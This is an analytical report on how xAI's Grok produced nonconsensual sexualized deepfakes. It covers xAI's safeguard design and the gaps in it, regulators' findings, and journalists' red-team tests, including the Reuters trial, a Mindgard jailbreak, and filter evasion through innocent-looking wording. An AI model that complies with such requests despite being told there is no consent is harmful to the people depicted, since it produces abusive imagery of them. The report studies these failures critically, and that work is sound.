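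X Corp. and xAI have released little information that would fill these gaps. X Corp. told the Privacy Commissioner that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts containing CSAM or nonconsensual intimate images after reports from users in Canada. That figure includes only posts that users reported and X agreed to remove, so it can't be used to estimate a worldwide total. The Commissioner took no position on the precise volume, but concluded that such images had been on the platforms, which neither company denied. X Corp. also said its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but the Commissioner found it unclear what total had been halved.

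## The safeguards an image generator can have and where Grok's failed

A developer can guard against sexual deepfakes at many stages, from assessing risks before launch to removing pictures that people have already seen. Each safeguard misses some cases, so companies usually combine several. The most detailed account of X Corp.'s and xAI's safeguards is the June 2026 report of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, who had written answers from both companies. The Commissioner concluded that they had launched image editing without properly assessing its risks, and that their safeguards were insufficient.

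### Risk assessment before launch

A risk assessment starts from a product's design and the assessors' best guesses about misuse, and should end with a list of changes to make before launch. A privacy impact assessment does this for the product's use of personal information. Such an assessment does not help with misuse that the assessors overlook or do not take seriously.

X Corp. carried out such an assessment for Aurora, the previous image model. It did not add Grok Imagine until March 2026, about eight months after the launch and more than two months after the flood of sexualized images began.

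xAI assessed Grok in general but never assessed the @Grok account separately. It told the Commissioner that there was no need, because the account only gave people another way to use two existing services, generating a picture and posting it on X. The Commissioner disagreed, since @Grok showed each picture to everyone who could see the thread.

xAI had considered sexual misuse. Its assessment mentioned that someone could use Grok to make photorealistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. Besides its other safeguards, xAI relied on limiting how many requests people could make without logging in, so that it could trace most misuse to an account and ban it. That limit was irrelevant to @Grok, because everyone who mentioned the account was already logged in to X. xAI rated the occasional generation of sexualized deepfakes a "low" risk and did not consider that large numbers of people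 might make them at once.

*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reported that X's own safety teams repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. In June 2025 a post about Grok undressing women drew more than 27 million views. The Commissioner's report does not date xAI's assessment, so the "low" rating may have looked reasonable when xAI wrote it, but it no longer did by the end of that summer.

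### Training data

A generator learns from pictures and their descriptions, so a developer can weaken its ability to produce nudity by removing nude pictures from the training data. But Ding and colleagues point out that researchers have found pornography and known CSAM in widely used image collections, and that some models could generate CSAM even after their developers had filtered the data. Filtering out nudity also leaves in swimwear, which appears in many ordinary photographs.

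xAI at first kept sexual material away from the people who review Grok's output. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, it advised several teams to skip such material so that they would not teach the chatbot to make it. In spring 2025 the company asked employees who helped train Grok to sign a waiver accepting exposure to sexual content, and by summer the advice to skip it had changed. One person who worked with the image generator said it had become acceptable to label AI-made nude images of people. The same person often saw requests to "undress" someone and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them.

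The 90% figure is one anonymous worker's impression. Labeled nude images can help a generator produce better ones, but developers also need them to train a classifier that blocks nudity. The change in the rules is stronger evidence of xAI's intentions, because the company had adopted the old rule specifically to keep Grok from learning to make sexual content.

Outsiders cannot tell whether xAI trained later versions of Grok on earlier undressing requests and the pictures Grok made in response. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores AI companies on disclosure, gave xAI a zero for explaining which data from its own products it used in training.

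### Written instructions to Grok

Developers also give a chatbot written instructions, which the model receives along with the user's message. These instructions are quick and easy to change, but the model can misinterpret them.

xAI published Grok's safety instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Belanger, in *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”*, reported for Ars Technica in January 2026 that xAI had last updated them two months earlier. A GitHub user, pre63, in *Safety Instructions*, posted a longer copy whose wording matches the passages Belanger quoted.

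In that copy, xAI tells Grok to refuse requests that show "clear intent" to engage in any of 12 prohibited activities. The list includes making CSAM, hacking and building weapons, but not making sexual images of real adults without their consent. xAI also tells Grok not to enforce any additional content policies.

xAI's acceptable use policy does forbid users from "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner", according to Gold's CNN report, *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*. But xAI left such images off the list of things Grok should refuse. The copy is addressed to the Grok 4 chatbot, and xAI may have given @Grok or the image model further rules.

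In its instructions to Grok, xAI prohibits CSAM, including fictional depictions, but also says to assume good intent and not to take "teenage" or "girl" as proof that someone is underage. This leniency makes sense for a text chatbot, since many adults call themselves girls and a stricter rule would block harmless questions. But when Grok edits a photograph, a wrong guess about age can result in a sexualized image of a real child.

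Alex Georges, who runs AetherLab, which sells safety systems for AI products, told Belanger that a chatbot can't act on "clear intent" because users can hide their intent. He added that an innocent request can also produce a sexualized image of a child. This can happen when the request mentions both an activity that the model's training images mostly show young people doing and a job that they mostly show people doing in revealing clothes. Georges has a commercial interest in this argument and was partly guessing how xAI's checks work, but the example does not depend on xAI's design.

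xAI also trained the "clear intent" standard into the model. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), a technical summary published in November, the company trained Grok to refuse requests with "a clear intent to violate the law" without refusing too many sensitive ones. The standard was unchanged in xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), published in April, three months after the scandal. Putting a clothed adult into a bikini is usually legal in the United States, so Grok could have followed this rule perfectly and still made most of the pictures that caused the outcry.

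### How a swimwear request gets through

Suppose a woman posts a photo of herself in a dress, and a stranger asks Grok to put her in a bikini. Grok's written instructions don't clearly prohibit this, but software can still check the request, the original photo and the generated image.

A request filter either blocks a user's prompt or lets it through. The simplest kind looks for particular words, and a better one uses a classifier to judge the meaning of the whole message. xAI told the Privacy Commissioner that it already filtered both requests and results before the scandal, and gave the example of classifiers that look for words such as "child". Users can get around a word list by choosing innocent-looking words, and the companies said some had done so.

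That explains only some of the failures. Bouchaud found that @Grok had complied with openly sexual requests about a teenager who had posted a picture of herself, so the filter either did not cover such requests or did not work.

xAI's published tests cannot settle which. The Grok 4.1 card lists CSAM among the subjects of its request filters but gives results only for biology and chemistry. The filter missed 3% of prohibited biology requests, and 20% when the testers added text designed to trick it. For chemistry, the figures were 0% and 12%. The card also reports that Grok answered only 5% to 7% of harmful chat requests in an internal test, but that test used requests that broke xAI's own policy. If the policy allowed swimwear edits, Grok could score well while making them.

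The stranger's words in the example are not suspicious in themselves, because a shopper might use the same ones to see how a swimsuit would look on her.

The next check estimates whether the uploaded photograph shows a real person and how old that person looks. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that developers can certainly build a system that scans a picture for children and makes the AI more cautious when it finds one. Adler said such a system responds more slowly, uses more computing power and refuses some harmless requests.

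Software cannot reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old, so an age check meant to protect older teenagers has to set the limit well above 18, which also blocks images of many adults. In Bouchaud's sample, 92% of the women looked younger than 30, and a rule that treated anyone who looked under 23 as a possible minor would have affected about half of them.

It is unclear how Grok checked age before January. xAI told the Commissioner that its measures included keyword classifiers and lists of known CSAM, and later said it had improved its detection of images of minors. Any earlier check had serious gaps, because some of the children in Bouchaud's sample of Grok's pictures looked younger than five.

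The woman in the example is an adult, so her photo passes an age check. The edit is abusive because she did not agree to it, and neither the photo nor the request shows that. Both would be the same if she had typed the request herself or asked a friend to.

X knew which account had posted the photo and which was asking for the edit. A rule that people could make swimwear edits only of pictures they had posted themselves would have stopped the strangers requesting edits under Julie Yukari's photo. It would not have stopped someone who saved her photo and posted it again, and it would have refused a friend who had her permission. The companies told the Commissioner that they had no process for getting consent from the people shown.

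Users cannot do much to protect their photos in advance. Researchers have developed tools that make tiny changes to a photo, meant to spoil later AI edits. *BODYBENCH* (2026) tested four such tools against nudification, using 648 computer-generated pictures of clothed adults. Only one worked, in a single setup, and only when the defender had guessed exactly which part of the picture the attacker would alter.

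The last check examines the finished picture, so it can catch harmful results however the user worded the request. Georges recommended using separate systems for this, because a generator that checks its own work repeats its own mistakes. xAI said it had such a check. But a nudity filter looks for uncovered genitals or breasts, so a picture of someone in a bikini passes. X's policy on nonconsensual nudity, dated December 2021, had a similar gap. According to WIRED's *Grok Is Pushing AI Undressing Mainstream*, it banned digitally putting someone's face on another person's "nude body".

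The gap was more in the rules than in the technology. Bouchaud used a small Google model to identify people in minimal attire, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate used a small OpenAI model for its count. xAI could have run a similar check on each picture before posting it.

Allowing nudity in some pictures makes the check harder. Musk said that in the United States, with its adult setting on, Grok would allow upper-body nudity of "imaginary adult humans". The software therefore cannot block all nudity and must also decide whether a realistic face belongs to a real person. Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content* reported that some xAI workers had come across AI-made CSAM. In the same article, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford warned that a company that draws no hard line will face "more gray areas".

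### What a stricter rule would cost

xAI could have refused every edit that left an identifiable person wearing less than in the original photo. Such a rule does not need to detect consent, because it applies to everyone. It would stop the stranger in the example, and it would also stop the shopper, the adult-content creator who wants a revealing picture of herself and the user who wants to see a politician in swimming trunks. Musk's bikini picture of himself would also have broken the rule.

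The software would compare the clothing before and after an edit, so it would still allow most ordinary edits, such as changing a background, restoring an old family photo or adding a hat, even if the original showed someone on a beach. A broader rule against any picture of a real person in swimwear would be easier to apply but would also block those beach photos. Neither rule would block an edit that sexualizes someone through a pose without changing their clothes.

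Nobody has measured how many harmless edits either rule would refuse, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimates give an idea of the scale. Grok posted about 420,000 pictures a day in the period it studied, about 270,000 of them sexualized. If a filter that blocked all sexualized pictures also wrongly blocked 5% of the other 150,000, it would refuse about 7,500 of those a day by mistake. The larger loss would be the unknown share of the 270,000 that were harmless or made with consent. Those users would lose a picture they wanted, while wrongly allowing a request could leave someone with a public sexual deepfake.

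The Privacy Commissioner similarly found that xAI and X Corp. could have offered a less invasive editing tool at comparable cost and with comparable benefits. The report gives no figure for that cost.

### The decision to publish

Most services return a picture only to the person who asked for it, but @Grok posted it in the thread. David Thiel, former chief technology officer of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told Siddiqui and colleagues that Grok was "completely unlike" any other service for altering images.

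X could have sent the edit privately to the person who requested it, or held it until the person who posted the original photo approved. It could have asked for approval through notifications, which is how Yukari learned about the requests. A hold would have made Grok slower and less entertaining, and it would not have helped people whose photos someone else had posted. But it would have let many women refuse before the picture appeared, without requiring any advance in AI.

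The Commissioner accepted that verifying the consent of everyone shown might be impractical on a general social network. But the companies had chosen to build the product that way, so in the Commissioner's view the difficulty did not reduce their obligations.

People who worked at X and xAI told Gold that X's safety team had little or no oversight of what Grok posted. According to Ars Technica, a programmer complained that users who got an inappropriate image by accident could not delete it from Grok's account.

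### Monitoring and removal

Once a picture is public, a platform relies on user reports and its own searches to find it. It can then remove the picture, suspend the account that requested it and, if necessary, inform the police. By then other people may have seen or copied the picture.

Platforms find much CSAM by hash matching. Software converts each known illegal image into a short code, called a hash, and checks new uploads against a list of these hashes. This works well against old images that people keep sharing. Siddiqui and colleagues reported that X's filters were poorly equipped for images Grok had just made, because those images were not on any list. Hash matching helps with a new image only after someone has found it and added its hash.

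Finding new CSAM requires a classifier. Someone with knowledge of xAI questioned whether the company was still using CSAM detection tools from two outside suppliers, Thorn and Hive, and told Gold that relying on Grok itself would be riskier. Thorn said it no longer worked directly with X, and Hive did not respond, so it is unclear what xAI was using.

Reporting works badly for pictures that never appear in public. xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* explains that anyone can report a picture made with Grok, even without an account, by opening the chat or link that contains it. But if a stranger makes a picture of a woman in a private chat, she has no link to open and may not know the picture exists.

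The companies took 11 days from their first searches for violating content to block @Grok from making it, and the Commissioner found this too slow. During those 11 days, X could remove pictures and suspend users, but Grok kept making new pictures. X Corp., however, wrote in its updated privacy assessment that the incident "evidences the effectiveness" of its response protocol.

### Decisions inside xAI

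Several reports attribute the weak safeguards to Musk's priorities. Siddiqui and colleagues wrote that after Musk left his government role in May 2025, he pushed to make Grok more popular and promoted "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spend talking to it. As part of that effort, xAI released sexualized AI companions and loosened its limits on sexual material. The reporters interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of the two companies and obtained internal documents.

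Someone with knowledge of xAI told Gold that Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" and that, at a meeting in the weeks before the scandal, he was "really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok Imagine. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* says former employees gave The Verge a similar account, and one of them claimed that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship.

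Siddiqui and colleagues found that xAI's team for preventing major harms had two or three people for most of 2025, compared with dozens on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. Gold named three people who had worked on safety and announced their departures around the time of that meeting: Norman Mu, Alex Chen and Vincent Stark, the head of product safety. In November, The Information reported that X had laid off half of an engineering team that worked partly on trust and safety, and that employees were worried about Grok's image generator in particular. X's safety teams struggled to work out whom at xAI to contact with concerns.

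Most of these sources are anonymous, and some had left the companies and may hold grudges. Musk and xAI did not answer the reporters' detailed questions. But the accounts agree, and the waiver The Washington Post obtained supports the claim that xAI had decided to work with sexual content. Neither the accounts nor the waiver shows that anyone at xAI wanted Grok to undress strangers. The companies told the Commissioner that they never intended Grok to make sexualized deepfakes of identifiable people.

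### How OpenAI's and Google's rules compare

OpenAI, Google and xAI had fairly similar written rules. OpenAI told CNN that it "strictly prohibits" using its models to make content that exploits or harms children. Drecksler (2025), in *Google and OpenAI chatbots strip women in photos to bikinis*, noted that both OpenAI and Google also had policies against sexually explicit content and against altering someone's likeness without consent. xAI's acceptable use policy banned the sexualization of children and pornographic depictions of real people. The clearest difference was that OpenAI's and Google's rules, as Drecksler described them, depended on consent, while xAI's rule on depicting adults banned only pornography. Editing a photo to put a stranger in a bikini without their consent would therefore break OpenAI's and Google's rules but might not break xAI's.

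Those rules did not stop people from making such edits. WIRED's *Google’s and OpenAI’s Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis* reported in December 2025, just before the Grok scandal, that users of Gemini and ChatGPT were turning photos of clothed women into realistic bikini deepfakes and advising one another how to do it. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) describes a case, verified by WIRED, in which a user posted a photo of a woman in a sari and asked others to alter her clothing. Reddit later banned a forum where users had shared such advice.

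More explicit images have also got through. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (July 2026) reported that Mindgard, an AI security testing company, had used the same fairly simple technique to get both ChatGPT and Grok to make graphic sexual and violent pictures. Gold noted that researchers have also found videos from OpenAI's Sora app that appeared to show minors in sexualized clothing or positions.

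People could evade other companies' filters as well as xAI's, and no company's software can detect consent. But how often safeguards fail and how much effort it takes to get past them still matter. Georges gave the hypothetical example of one company's product that fails against 30% of attempts to produce CSAM and another's that fails against 1%, which he called "a massive difference". WIRED's report shows that Gemini and ChatGPT could fail, but not how often. Users were trading advice, which suggests that at least some of them needed it. Reuters' review found that a plain request was often enough on X.

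xAI itself chose to post the results automatically under other people's photos, to market sexual content as a feature and to launch without assessing @Grok separately. In August 2025, when Grok Imagine was new, the deepfakes expert Henry Ajder told Mashable (2025) that xAI was not unique in having these problems but appeared to be doing less about them than other major companies.

Other companies' safeguards could become more like Grok's. David Evan Harris, who worked on responsible AI at Meta until 2023, told The Washington Post that most companies had at first avoided letting people make realistic images of real people, but were now loosening those limits to show user growth.

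### Is the user or the designer responsible?

X Corp. and xAI argued to the Privacy Commissioner that "users bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate". The user chooses the photo, writes the request and decides what to do with the result. xAI compared this to any other personal or artistic use of a tool. Musk attributed the failures to "adversarial hacking", which he said xAI fixes when it finds it.

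Part of this argument is right. The stranger in the swimwear example knows he hasn't asked the woman's permission, but the software has no such information. *Chatbot-driven sexual abuse?*, Fedorczyk's criticism of Grok's design, also concludes that the real perpetrators are human. Determined users will get around some safeguards whatever a company does, as Pfefferkorn said in PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*. Pfefferkorn added that even a platform acting in good faith would find it hard to build effective ones.

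But the designer's responsibility is a separate question from the user's guilt. The Commissioner answered that the companies were accountable for what the tool made because they had built, hosted and offered it as part of their business. Unlike the maker of a camera or a photo editor, xAI ran the system that produced each picture and could have refused any request before producing one. Its own account then published the result. Sandi Johnson, a lawyer at RAINN, argued that before X added Grok, it had been a "passive publisher" of what users made, but that it no longer was.

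The companies also had reason to expect the misuse. xAI's assessment mentioned sexual exploitation, employees and outside groups had warned about it, and in May 2025 the press had reported that Grok was undressing women in images. In 2024 X had signed voluntary principles against image-based sexual abuse, including fake images. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who helped form the group behind the principles, told Belanger that X was not doing what it had promised.

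A later document is weaker evidence because it was written after the scandal and so does not show what xAI expected in 2025. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that a filing before the stock market launch of SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February 2026, acknowledged that Grok's more permissive modes carried "heightened risks", including nonconsensual imagery.

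The companies' argument is most convincing when a user works hard to trick a system that refuses ordinary abusive requests. Thousands of people simply asked Grok to put a stranger in a bikini, and xAI had not clearly instructed Grok to refuse, so the argument is much less convincing in those cases. Whether the companies are liable in an American court is a separate question that depends on Section 230 and on what counts as an intimate image.

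## The restrictions X imposed and what tests of them found

When the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act on 13 January 2026, the only restriction X had announced on Grok's images was that people needed a paid subscription to get them from the @Grok account. Anyone could still use Grok's image tools for free in its app, on its website or through the edit button on X. On 14 January, X announced a broader restriction that blocked editing real people into revealing clothing.

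### Limiting @Grok to paying users, 8 to 9 January

The first restriction appeared overnight between 8 and 9 January. When users without a subscription asked @Grok for a picture, it replied that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers" and gave a link to subscribe, Gold reported in *After ‘Digital Undressing’ Criticism, Elon Musk’s Grok Limits Some Image Generation*. X had previously offered both for free up to a daily limit, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

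The limit applied only to @Grok's replies. Gold pointed out that any user could still edit a picture on X with the "Edit Image" button, and that the app and website still made images and videos for free. A user whom @Grok had refused could edit the same photo with the button and post the result himself. @Grok would no longer post it under the photo, however, which spared some women from seeing it in their notifications.

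A subscription requirement can discourage abuse by charging users and linking a payment to their accounts, but it does not check what paying users ask for. Conger and colleagues reported that the requirement significantly reduced the number of images @Grok made. They gave no figure for how many of the remaining images were sexualized.

The companies later told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that on 8 January xAI had also stopped @Grok from making sexualized deepfakes of identifiable people for any user. X publicly announced such a block on 14 January.

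AI Forensics found that the share of @Grok's images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January, which supports the companies' account. Charging for images would reduce their number but would not obviously change the proportion that were sexualized, unless paying users wanted very different pictures. Some of the fall may have come from the trend fading, and some of the images may date from after the 14 January announcement. But if the companies are right, @Grok was already blocking many of these edits when the Senate voted, though X had not yet announced this.

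### Blocking revealing edits, 14 January

*Undressed Images Spur Regulators* distinguishes two restrictions in X's 14 January announcement. Worldwide, @Grok would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for paying subscribers. X would also stop users in places where such images are illegal from generating pictures of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing, both through @Grok and in the private Grok chat inside X. TechSpot named the UK as one of these places.

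Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, described the restrictions as preventing Grok from undressing images of real people, but X had promised less than that. Neither part of the announcement covered Grok's separate app or website. The location rule would rarely apply in the United States, where a bikini picture of an adult is usually legal, so the private chat inside X also stayed largely unrestricted there.

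The companies gave the Privacy Commissioner a broader account, saying that on 14 January they had extended @Grok's existing block to the private chat, the app and the website for all users. Tests over the next two weeks showed that any such block often failed.

On the day of the announcement, Musk asked on X whether anyone could "actually break Grok image moderation", according to TechSpot. Reuters reporters began their own test the same day.

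X Corp. also gave its safety staff new training and issued stricter internal guidelines on 16 and 22 January. It did not tell the Commissioner what had changed in them.

### Putting Grok Imagine behind a subscription, March

In the third week of March, people without a subscription began losing access to Grok Imagine. CTech reported that xAI had also tightened the quotas for paying users, and that people on X were arguing over whether this was a technical fault or an attempt to sell subscriptions. According to LatestLY's *xAI Restricts Grok Imagine Image and Video Generation to SuperGrok Subscribers*, an xAI employee confirmed that the tool would be for paying users only "in the near term". A post reproduced in the article attributed the restriction to user growth.

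xAI later presented what appears to be the same change to the Privacy Commissioner as a measure against harmful content. It may have served both purposes, but the explanation that circulated in March had nothing to do with safety. The ban was also incomplete. It covered the Imagine tab of the app and website, while free users could still make a limited number of pictures in the chat tab.

By June, xAI had told the Commissioner about further safeguards. It said it had become better at recognizing and rejecting requests to remove or alter someone's clothing and at detecting images of minors, and that it was searching social media for pictures that broke its rules. It was still testing a system that would consider the context of a request. Of these measures, rejecting requests to alter clothing comes closest to addressing the typical abuse of January, because it applies whether or not the resulting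 image would show nudity.

### What @Grok still made

The restrictions had the clearest effect on @Grok. Conger and colleagues found that by 22 January the account was largely ignoring requests to put women in bikinis, but that it had made pictures of women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

X had promised to block "revealing clothing such as bikinis", which arguably includes one-piece bathing suits. The result suggests that the new filter was better at detecting particular garments than the purpose of the request, since a stranger who wants to humiliate a woman photographed in a dress can do so with either kind of swimsuit.

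### What the app, the website and the private chat still made

On 19 January, five days after X's announcement, AI Forensics examined the 2,000 user conversations in which it found mostly nudity and sexual activity. Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reported this as evidence that people could get around the restrictions by using Grok's website or Grok Imagine instead of X. That is probably right, but people may have made some of the material before the block, since 19 January is the date of the analysis. AI Forensics was also still finding Grok Imagine pictures of people it suspected were minors, and reported them to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French organization that flags illegal content.

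Euronews, Desmarais's outlet, asked Grok for a sexual image on 20 January. Grok refused, replying that xAI had blocked pictures of real people in revealing clothing and that users could not "reliably" get naked images from it. Like the 1 January apology, this reply was generated text, not a reliable account of what xAI had done. The single refusal is also weak evidence that the restrictions worked, because a tool that usually complies will still sometimes refuse.

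CBS News ran a broader check on 26 January, using a photograph of a reporter who had consented to the test. Its report, *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent*, says that Grok made pictures of the reporter in a transparent bikini, both in the free app and in the Grok tool for verified users on X. The testers used a device in the UK, then made it appear to be in Belgium and in the United States, and Grok complied each time. The UK result is the most damaging for X because the company's location rule was supposed to apply there.

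Grok's explanation to CBS News was that it had not identified the person in the picture and therefore treated the edit as fiction. This may not be the real reason, but the result was the same as if xAI had adopted that rule. Such a rule would protect private individuals least, because a model is much less likely to recognize them than a celebrity.

Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes how a Verge reporter uploaded photos of himself and asked Grok to remove his clothes. Grok did so for free in the app, in the chat on X and on the website, which did not require an account. xAI's risk assessment had relied on tracing most misuse to an account and banning it, which xAI cannot do when the user has no account.

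Other tests make it unlikely that xAI fixed the problem for women only, a possibility Engadget raised. Gulf News' *X still allows users to post sexualised images by Grok AI tool* summarizes a Guardian test in which Grok turned pictures of modestly dressed women into short videos of them undressing. The Guardian could then post the videos on X without moderation. So even after @Grok stopped publishing most of this material, X did not reliably catch it when users uploaded it.

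None of these tests gives a separate result for the edit button. The Privacy Commissioner found that the button opened Grok's website, so the website results are probably the best guide to it.

### The Reuters trial

Reuters' test was the most informative because its reporters counted their requests, repeated the trial and compared Grok with its rivals. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that nine Reuters reporters in the US and UK, six men and three women, gave Grok fully clothed photos of themselves and one another. They asked it to show the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and invented stories in which that person was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not consented.

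In the first round, from 14 to 16 January, Grok produced sexualized images in response to 45 of 55 requests (82%). In 31 of those cases, the reporters had told Grok that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said that they would use the pictures to degrade the person. One reporter told Grok that a colleague had been abused as a child, and later that the colleague had seen the pictures and was crying, but Grok kept making more.

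Reuters then asked xAI for comment and ran a second round of tests on 27 and 28 January, in which Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests (67%). Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything, and the samples are too small to settle the question. If Grok's behavior had stayed the same, a difference at least this large between the two rounds would appear by chance about one time in ten.

Over both rounds, 24 requests did not produce a sexualized image of the person in the photo. Grok called the request inappropriate in only seven of these cases. In others it gave no answer, returned a generic error message or drew a different, apparently invented person. Reuters often could not establish whether xAI had intended these outcomes.

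The trial also weakens the best excuse for an image generator, that software cannot tell whether someone has consented, because the reporters told Grok that the person had not. xAI's published instructions had not listed such images of adults among the things to refuse. This may explain Grok's behavior, but Reuters could not test the cause.

Reuters put the same or nearly the same requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three declined every time and usually warned against making such content. WIRED had reported in December that ChatGPT's and Gemini's safeguards were far from perfect, but these refusals showed that chatbots in January 2026 could turn down users who openly admitted having no permission.

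The reporters wrote the requests themselves, so the percentages do not measure how often Grok complied with ordinary users. They did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the trial did not test how often Grok would have made images that count as intimate under US law. They also tested the chatbot and not @Grok's public replies, which by then had stopped producing sexualized images on the earlier scale.

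### Later evidence, June to November

WIRED reported in June 2026 that people were still using Grok to make and host sexual deepfakes. A July test by Mindgard got graphic images out of both Grok and ChatGPT. This is weaker evidence against xAI in particular than the Reuters trial, because Mindgard had to use a trick and ChatGPT failed too.

Oregon and Virginia sued over Grok's images on 23 November, as OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) reported. In a public statement quoted in Harrison Dupré's *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (2026), X said it had "acted promptly" to tighten Grok Imagine's protections after people misused it. X said these protections were meant to block any request for explicit images of minors or real people.

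In January, X had promised to stop edits that put real people in revealing clothing. The November statement could be a narrower promise, because the word "explicit" may not cover a bikini picture. The word "promptly" is also hard to accept, because 11 days passed between the companies' first searches for such images and the first block.

The statement again blamed users who worked "aggressively" to get around the safeguards and called for prosecuting them. xAI had sued one of its own users in July, accusing him of making CSAM with Grok. But prosecution depends on good information about the offender. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects reports of CSAM in the United States, has said xAI almost always omits key details from its reports. According to Harrison Dupré, this makes more than 90% of them useless.

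### Did the restrictions work?

X's restrictions worked partly, and mainly on the @Grok account. AI Forensics compared the account's output before and after the first restrictions and found a large drop, and the New York Times and Reuters found that the flood of sexualized images had ended. Nobody can say how much the payment rule and the first block on sexualized edits each contributed, because they reportedly began on the same day.

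Ending the public replies helped a great deal, because they had shown each picture to the target and her followers. But by the time the restrictions began, @Grok had already posted about three million sexualized images, according to an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

The tests show that Grok kept making sexualized pictures of real people in the app, on the website and in the private chat, often on request and for free. They cannot show whether it did so less than before, because nobody had run the same tests in December and xAI had no reliable count. They also cannot show how many users moved to these products after X restricted @Grok.

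xAI could have put the same check on every image the model made, wherever the request came from. xAI says it extended the block to all its products on 14 January, but two weeks later Reuters got sexualized images from two-thirds of its requests. Either the extension was much weaker than the block on @Grok or it did not work, and only xAI has the data to show which.

### What the Privacy Commissioner asked for

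The Privacy Commissioner of Canada, who had more access to the companies, reached a similar conclusion in a report of 11 June. The Commissioner called their January response insufficient, partly because people could still make and share sexual deepfakes on X afterward. xAI had also given no figures to show that its measures worked in the app or on the website.

The Commissioner accepted that the companies had since added several layers of safeguards, but found that the companies had not shown that the safeguards worked. They had said only that the measures would improve their ability to detect and prevent abuse. The Commissioner therefore upheld the complaint and did not consider it resolved.

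The most drastic recommendation was to suspend Grok Imagine on all products until the companies could prove that their safeguards were sufficient. They refused, arguing that their new measures made a suspension unnecessary. They did agree to the following:

- quarterly reports to the Commissioner, with statistics on how well their safeguards and their removal of harmful content work;
- a yearly audit by an independent outside firm, covering @Grok, the private chat on X, and the app and website, until they have fully resolved the problem;
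- evidence within six months that they regularly look for sexual deepfakes, and not only after an incident;
- a formal process, also within six months, for finding privacy risks in new products.

The audits could repeatedly measure each product's success rate using access to the system, which the journalists' tests did not do. The audits' value will depend on how the auditors choose their test requests. If they count only images that break xAI's own policy, they could miss swimwear edits, as xAI's internal tests may have done.

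Canada's Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, cannot fine the companies or order them to do anything. When they refused to suspend the tool, he said, "I can't force them to do it," according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*. He would have to go to court, a process he called lengthy and expensive. The six-month deadlines fall around 11 December 2026.

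## How the DEFIANCE Act passed the Senate and what part Grok played

Dick Durbin, a Democratic senator from Illinois, first introduced the DEFIANCE Act after an earlier wave of sexual deepfakes on X, almost two years before the Senate passed it on 13 January 2026. The Senate had already passed one version on 23 July 2024, three weeks before Grok could make images. The Grok scandal may have affected when the Senate passed the bill in 2026 and how much support it had, but it was not why the bill was introduced.

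### The first bill, January to July 2024

In late January 2024, AI-made sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on 4chan and X. One post drew more than 47 million views before it came down. X blocked searches for Swift's name for two days, and the White House press secretary expressed concern. Durbin introduced the DEFIANCE Act on 30 January, according to GovInfo, the federal government's publishing site. Its supporters included the Republicans Lindsey Graham and Josh Hawley and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

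The Senate has little time for debates and recorded votes, so it passes most bills by unanimous consent. A senator asks the chamber to pass a bill, and it passes if nobody objects. An objector does not have to give a reason. In 2024, an objection blocked an attempt to pass the Take It Down Act. According to *Sen. Cruz’s Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake ‘Revenge Porn’ Blocked*, a Senate Commerce Committee release from the bill's Republican sponsor, Ted Cruz, the Democrat Cory Booker objected without explanation, while every other senator was willing to let the bill pass.

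Durbin first asked for unanimous consent on 12 June 2024, and Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, objected. Their exchange appears in *Unanimous Consent Request* (2024) in the Congressional Record, the official transcript of debates in Congress. Lummis said she strongly supported the bill's purpose but found its definitions and its "wide net of liability" too broad. She worried that platforms unknowingly hosting deepfakes would have to police everything their users posted, and that even platforms trying to remove illegal material would face frivolous lawsuits.

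Lummis preferred a bill by Cruz and Klobuchar, presumably the Take It Down Act, that focused on publishers and knowing distributors. As enacted, that law also puts a duty on platforms, but only after a victim asks for an image's removal.

Durbin replied that there was "no liability under this proposed law for tech platforms". He added that victims could sue only people who knew that the person shown had not consented, or who recklessly disregarded whether she had. Before Lummis spoke, Durbin had quoted the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group that considered the bill narrow enough to comply with the First Amendment.

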